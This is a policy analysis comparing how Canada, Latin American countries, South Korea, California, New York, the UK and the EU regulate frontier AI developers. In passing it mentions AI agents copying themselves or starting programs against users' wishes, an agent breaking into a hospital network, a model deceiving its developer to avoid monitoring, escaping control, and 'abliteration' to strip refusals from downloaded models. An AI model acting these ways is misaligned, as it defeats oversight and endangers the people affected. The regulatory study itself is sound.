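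A moratorium would be hard to draft and harder to enforce. Many Canadian programmers already use these agents, which are useful partly because they can copy files and start other programs. A workable ban would have to single out agents that do these things against their users' wishes, but evaluators can't reliably show that a model will never do so. His proposal for monitoring is easier to defend. He said governments have "little to no visibility" into how many agents there are or what they do, and asked Ottawa to get better information from AI companies, data centres and internet providers.

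Tessari L'Allié later called C-34 a good first step, which is consistent with this testimony. His group could build on the bill's regulator and chatbot duties, but the bill includes neither the ban nor the monitoring of agents.

Tessari L'Allié and Duvenaud both think Canada would do the most good abroad. Tessari L'Allié wants it to convene talks and prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once they see that they have no alternative. Duvenaud suggested a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with some economic weight but no leading laboratories. Together they might be large enough that the United States and China would have to include them in the talks. According to Ste-Marie, Bengio had been on the radio that morning making a similar case for partnerships.

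### Voluntary promises and the leverage of a market

Advocates of binding rules have good reason to distrust declarations. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call is too weak, and the text sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Companies promise to support independent evaluators only as far as this is consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could probably keep that promise without changing anything.

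Duvenaud told MPs that Anthropic's safety policy had committed it never to release a model that it couldn't prove was safe. As the models improved, the company found that it could prove neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. He said that stopping alone would have destroyed the company "to no one's benefit", so it removed the provision in early 2026. Duvenaud had helped write the policy and was sympathetic to the company's position. His example shows why one company's voluntary promise is weakest when competition makes it hard to keep.

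A law that covers every developer selling in a country removes some of the competitive pressure on careful companies, because they no longer lose customers there to careless ones. Whether developers comply depends on the size of the market. Canada alone is a small part of the world economy, while the EU's economy is roughly two-thirds the size of America's. If Canada, Australia, Brazil and the EU asked for the same test results, a developer could hardly give up all those customers to avoid sharing the results.

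Middle powers could each pass their own law using common definitions, and their leverage would grow as more countries joined. This is more promising than a treaty that depends on the United States and China agreeing first. Canada would also have reason to copy an existing rule closely, since a new Canadian threshold would only make compliance harder.

### What a national rule could add

California and the EU already require some frontier developers to manage severe risks, and the companies have made further promises in Paris. A Canadian or Brazilian rule is worth having if it adds to these requirements and promises without placing an unacceptable burden on the country. The benefit varies widely between a duty to report incidents, a right of access for evaluators and conditions on selling a model.

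#### Reporting incidents

The Canadian government learned only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting that OpenAI had flagged the shooter and kept the warning to itself. Solomon told MPs that he then summoned the company's senior staff to Ottawa, spoke to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and demanded that the company review other past cases with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. OpenAI responded to his requests.

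That case concerned a dangerous user, and a law that makes companies report users to the police raises difficult privacy questions. A duty to report what a model has done, or what a weakness in its safeguards allows, would be simpler. For example, a developer might discover that its agent had broken into a Canadian hospital's network, or that a trick for getting weapons instructions worked on the version sold in Canada. An American law might require the developer to tell American officials, who could take weeks to tell the Canadian government or decide the information was too sensitive to share. The Mexican government would have wanted to hear about the attack on its systems as soon as Anthropic noticed it.

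The law could easily avoid duplication, the usual objection to this kind of duty, by letting a company send Canada a copy of any report it makes to California or the EU, with a note on Canadian victims. The duty would still fail if a company hid an incident at its own laboratory, since Canadian officials would be unlikely to find out unless an employee told them.

#### Access for evaluators

Canada has already obtained access to a restricted frontier model without a law. Solomon told the committee that Canada was part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected governments and organisations use its Mythos model to protect their systems. He also stressed his close contact with American security officials. Negotiation can therefore work for an ally that the United States trusts, but it might work less well for Peru or Colombia.

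Using a model to find flaws in a power grid's software differs from testing whether the model is safe to release. Under Glasswing, Anthropic chose who took part. A legal right of access would let the government choose, and would also cover Google and Meta, which haven't signed the Paris Call.

The right would be of little use to a country without staff to exercise it, and even Canada's institute has the budget for only a few serious evaluations a year. A small country could let a foreign institute carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Chile's law could, for instance, require a developer to show that a recognised institute had tested its model and to send the Chilean government a summary. Chile would then pay for one or two people who can understand the summary, rather than for a laboratory.

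#### Conditions on sale

A country could go further and forbid a company to sell a model until the model has passed certain tests. This gives the country the most leverage, but also the greatest risk of losing the service.

Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year in Canada and preparing the safety documents costs it $2 million. It would complain but have little reason to leave. If each release also had to wait three months for approval, the company might release new models in the United States first and give Canada low priority. Canadian firms would then be competing against American firms that had better software. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that delay would matter far more than paperwork.

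Canadians have already had to wait for AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the EU and Brazil in July 2023, but not to Canadians until February 2024, after a long dispute with Ottawa over payments for news. Some services can also disappear for everyone. After the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, Carney compared dependence on a few AI models to the risks behind the 2008 financial crisis (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). The more Canadian hospitals and banks depend on one model, the more harm an order against it would do, and a minister would know this before signing. American retaliation would add to the harm.

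An order to stop selling can also be hard to enforce. It would work well against a company with Canadian customers, a bank account and an office in Toronto, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. The Paris Call mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and no government can order thousands of unknown users to undo it. A legislature could require developers to test whether a model can be edited this way, but the tests would only help if they were done before the model was published.

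Loss of control is the hardest risk for Canada or Brazil to regulate, because conditions on sale don't cover models that a foreign developer keeps for its own use. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call covers internal use, but it works only if the company notices the problem and can still stop the model. Advocates of international agreements are right that a small country can't protect itself against this risk alone. A binding rule would have to come from the country where the laboratory is, or from a treaty that country had joined.

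The balance is different for weapons uplift, because a developer can test for it before release and a customer country can ask to see the results. Canada's least burdensome useful option would probably be a law that requires incident reports and a summary of dangerous-capability tests, accepts foreign versions of both, and leaves approval of models for later. Brazil could do the same with a few additions to Bill 2338, whose Article 30 already requires some developers to document their tests. Peru would gain less because it has fewer officials to act on the information, although even a small government would want to know if someone had used a frontier model to steal its citizens' data.

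## Testing the explanations against other jurisdictions

The rival explanations are hard to separate within Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru all lack frontier laboratories, have few people who can test models, depend heavily on American technology and have used European-style risk classes. Any of these could explain why they lack rules for frontier developers.

Other places combine these conditions differently. The EU, South Korea, California and New York have written rules for frontier developers, but the United Kingdom has not, even though it has a major laboratory and a strong testing institute.

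### What each explanation predicts

A cause is sufficient if it is enough by itself to keep frontier rules out of a law. One jurisdiction that had the cause and passed a frontier rule would disprove sufficiency. A cause is necessary if frontier rules are missing only where the cause is present, so a jurisdiction with neither the cause nor a frontier rule would disprove necessity.

Most political causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome. They only make it more likely, as rain makes car accidents more likely. Most people who drive in the rain arrive safely, and some drivers crash on dry roads.

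| Explanation | If the cause were sufficient | If the cause were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Early drafting | No text begun before ChatGPT would have a frontier rule | Every later text would have one |
| European template | No law with European-style risk classes would have one | Every legislature that ignored the European model would have one |
| No laboratories | No place without leading laboratories would have one | Every place with them would have one |
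| Weak capacity | No place without a strong testing body would have one | Every place with such a body would have one |
| Dependence on the United States | No place that relies on American models and trade would have one | Every place that does not would have one |
| Choice to put rights and present harms first | No law written to protect rights would have one | Rules would be missing only where legislators made this choice |

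### South Korea

South Korea enacted its AI Basic Act in January 2025, six weeks after Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338, and the Act took effect a year later. Much of it resembles the bills in the Americas. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists "high-impact" uses such as hiring, loan decisions, school assessment and running nuclear facilities. Canada's AIDA used the same label.

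Article 32 adds a separate rule for the most powerful AI. According to BSA (2026), a software trade association, the rule applies only to AI that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology, and risks a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The article does not mention weapons uplift or loss of control, but it gives Korea a capability threshold that none of the bills in the Americas has.

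In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that would require companies to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it, and to explain its cause and their response within 15 days of reporting it. BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, asked the ministry to wait for a working group that was reviewing the Act and would probably reconsider the compute threshold.

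BSA also pointed out a gap in how the draft notice assigns duties. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer added another 10²⁵ by fine-tuning it, the customer would take on all the duties of Article 32, including those for training it had no part in, and the developer would have none. Few customers could do this, since the fine-tuning alone would reach the EU's threshold.

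The Korean rule is light. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that Korea was the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier AI. But officials believed that no existing model met the conditions, according to a news report reproduced in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Some models had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by then, so the other two conditions, or developers' secrecy about compute, may have kept them outside the rule. The Act's maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

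Nearly 19 legislative proposals preceded Korea's AI Act, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*. An earlier merged bill, which centred on high-risk uses, passed a parliamentary subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the assembly's term ended in May 2024. Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit that month, and the next assembly's text included the compute rule. The Act left the threshold to a decree, and officials chose 10²⁶ after looking at foreign rules, including the American standard.

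### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The law addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve, for example, expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. According to the National Law Review, the definition covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from using it.

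Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include cases, even if nobody is hurt, where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

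California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Newsom was making the argument for deployment rules in the state where most of America's frontier developers are based. A year later, he signed SB 53, a less strict bill, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

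New York followed that blueprint closely. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

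The original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. The final version uses California's threshold and places the main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes. The two states also require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make further rules, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

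Frontier rules are unusual even in the United States. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. The Canadian and Latin American bills are therefore typical, and it may be more useful to ask what was unusual about the places that adopted frontier rules.

### The United Kingdom

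Britain's Labour Party took office in July 2024 after pledging in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as Computing's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* reports. The speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill.

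The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed on 18 November 2026 that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting and the power to stop a deployment. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release.

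Keeping the institute's access does seem to take effort. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to retain it. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other new models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London, but its parent company is American.

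On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, quotes his worry that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

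No Canadian or Latin American minister is known to have given this reason so plainly. Reynolds's remarks show that fear of losing access can persuade a government not to legislate, but he was explaining British policy in 2026, not what Brazilian senators were thinking in 2024. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, disagrees with Reynolds and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

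The British position isn't settled, either. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it understand and prevent AI cyber incidents, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes such a clause and ministers use it fully, Britain could have something close to a developer rule for cyber risks.

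### Comparing the cases

Each middle column of the table shows whether a proposed cause was present, and the last column shows whether the jurisdiction has a frontier rule.

| Place | Drafted before ChatGPT | European risk classes | Leading laboratories | Public testing capacity | Depends on the US | Rights a main aim | Frontier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Few | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes, 10²⁵ |
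| South Korea | Earlier bill only | Similar list of uses | Few, behind the frontier | New institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, 10²⁶ |
| California | No | No | Many | Little | Part of the US | No | Yes, 10²⁶ |
| New York | No | No | None based there | New office | Part of the US | No | Yes, 10²⁶, from January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No bill | No | One, American-owned | Strong | Yes | No bill | No |
| Canada | Yes | Partly | One, behind the frontier | Small institute | Yes | Partly | No |
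| Brazil | Yes | Yes | None | Weak | Yes | Yes | No threshold; some duties for systemic risk |
| Chile, Colombia and Peru | Mostly no | Yes | None | Weak | Yes | Partly | None known |

The EU started in 2021 and still added a frontier rule during its negotiations, so early drafting was not enough to keep such a rule out. A bill can also lack one without having been drafted early, since Colombia's 2025 bill is not known to contain a frontier rule. An early start may still have contributed to AIDA's form.

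Korea's law regulates a list of high-risk uses and also sets a compute threshold, so following a European template isn't sufficient to keep frontier rules out. It isn't necessary either, since Britain has no frontier rules and didn't follow that template. Copying does seem to matter, since New York took its definitions from California and Korea took its compute threshold partly from the United States. But legislatures copy frontier rules as well as risk classes, so copying alone doesn't explain why Chile took only the risk classes.

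The laboratory column is less clear. New York has no frontier developer based in the state, and Korea's developers are some way behind the leaders, but both have frontier rules, so a place doesn't need a leading laboratory to write one. The UK has a leading laboratory and no rule, so having a laboratory doesn't guarantee a rule either. But New York is in the same country as the companies it regulates, and Korea and the EU have at least some developers of notable models. None of the places with a frontier rule is as far from the industry as Peru, so having no laboratories at all might still be enough to explain why a place leaves out frontier rules.

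Britain is also the best test of the capacity argument. It has a strong testing institute but no statute regulating frontier developers, so weak capacity can't be the only reason governments go without one. California passed such a law without a large testing institute. Strong capacity may even discourage legislation if it depends on voluntary access. An institute that gets models early through developers' goodwill risks losing that access when its government proposes a law. Chile's data protection agency doesn't face this risk because it has no such access.

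Korea and the EU regulate frontier developers despite depending on the United States, so dependence alone isn't sufficient to explain why other countries don't. It is harder to tell whether dependence is necessary, because nearly every country outside the United States and China depends on American models to some extent. The best counterexample is the United States itself, which has no federal frontier statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Donald Trump's order of 11 December 2025 instead told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month anyway. A state that passes such a law can expect a federal lawsuit, but it doesn't have to worry about tariffs, as Canada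 and Brazil do.

A concern for rights was not enough to keep a frontier rule out of a law either. The first article of the Korean Act lists protecting human rights and dignity as a purpose, and the EU Act protects fundamental rights throughout. Reynolds refused a law because of concerns about access and competition between great powers, so a frontier rule can also be missing where nobody argued that rights should come first.

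### What so few cases can't settle

None of the six explanations is clearly sufficient or necessary, but several could have worked together. Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru all lack laboratories, have weak capacity and depend on the United States. No place in the table with all three conditions has a frontier rule, so the combination might be sufficient even though neither weak capacity nor dependence is sufficient alone. Testing this would require a country with almost no AI industry that wrote its own frontier rule.

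The four frontier thresholds also come from roughly two original decisions, one in Brussels and one in Washington. New York's law is largely a copy of California's, and California's threshold matches the one in President Joe Biden's 2023 order, which also influenced Korea. The legislatures that copied still chose to do so, but it would be wrong to treat the four as independent experiments.

These jurisdictions are in the table because they have frontier rules, which most countries lack. They can disprove a claim that some condition always prevents such rules, but they can't show how often it does. If a condition prevented frontier rules in nine countries out of ten, a table that included only the tenth would make the condition appear to have no effect.

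The yes-or-no entries also don't show large differences between laws. Korea and California both count as having a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a frontier developer would have much more reason to worry about California, where the fine can reach $1 million per violation.

### Canada and South Korea

Canada and South Korea make the most informative comparison because they are alike in many of the ways that might matter. Both are rich American allies with developers somewhat behind the frontier. Both set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, and in both countries early bills on high-impact or high-risk uses lapsed. Korea's next bill had a frontier rule. But after AIDA died, Canada wrote rules for chatbots and gave its institute more money.

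These similarities make it hard to attribute Canada's omission to early drafting, a shortage of laboratories or weak testing capacity. Korea has more developers than Canada, but Article 32 of its law was unlikely to apply to any of them at first. When Korea passed the law, it had no more experience testing frontier models than Canada did.

The largest remaining difference is trade. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, while Korea sent less than a fifth. Canadian ministers therefore had more to fear from a dispute over technology rules. But Korea was also under pressure. It negotiated tariffs with the Trump administration during 2025 and promised in November not to discriminate against American companies in its digital regulation. Two months later its decree still set the threshold at 10²⁶, perhaps because the fines were small and officials thought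 no existing model qualified.

Timing could also explain the difference between Korea and Canada. Korea's assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the government only had to set the compute threshold afterwards. Canada would have had to start a new bill in 2025, after Vance's Paris speech and during a trade war.

Japan makes the trade explanation less convincing. Much like Korea, it sends roughly a fifth of its exports to the United States, and it has had an AI safety institute since February 2024. Its AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use but sets no compute threshold or penalties. Korea may therefore have passed a frontier rule for its own reasons, such as its role as co-host of the Seoul summit and its desire to lead on AI safety.
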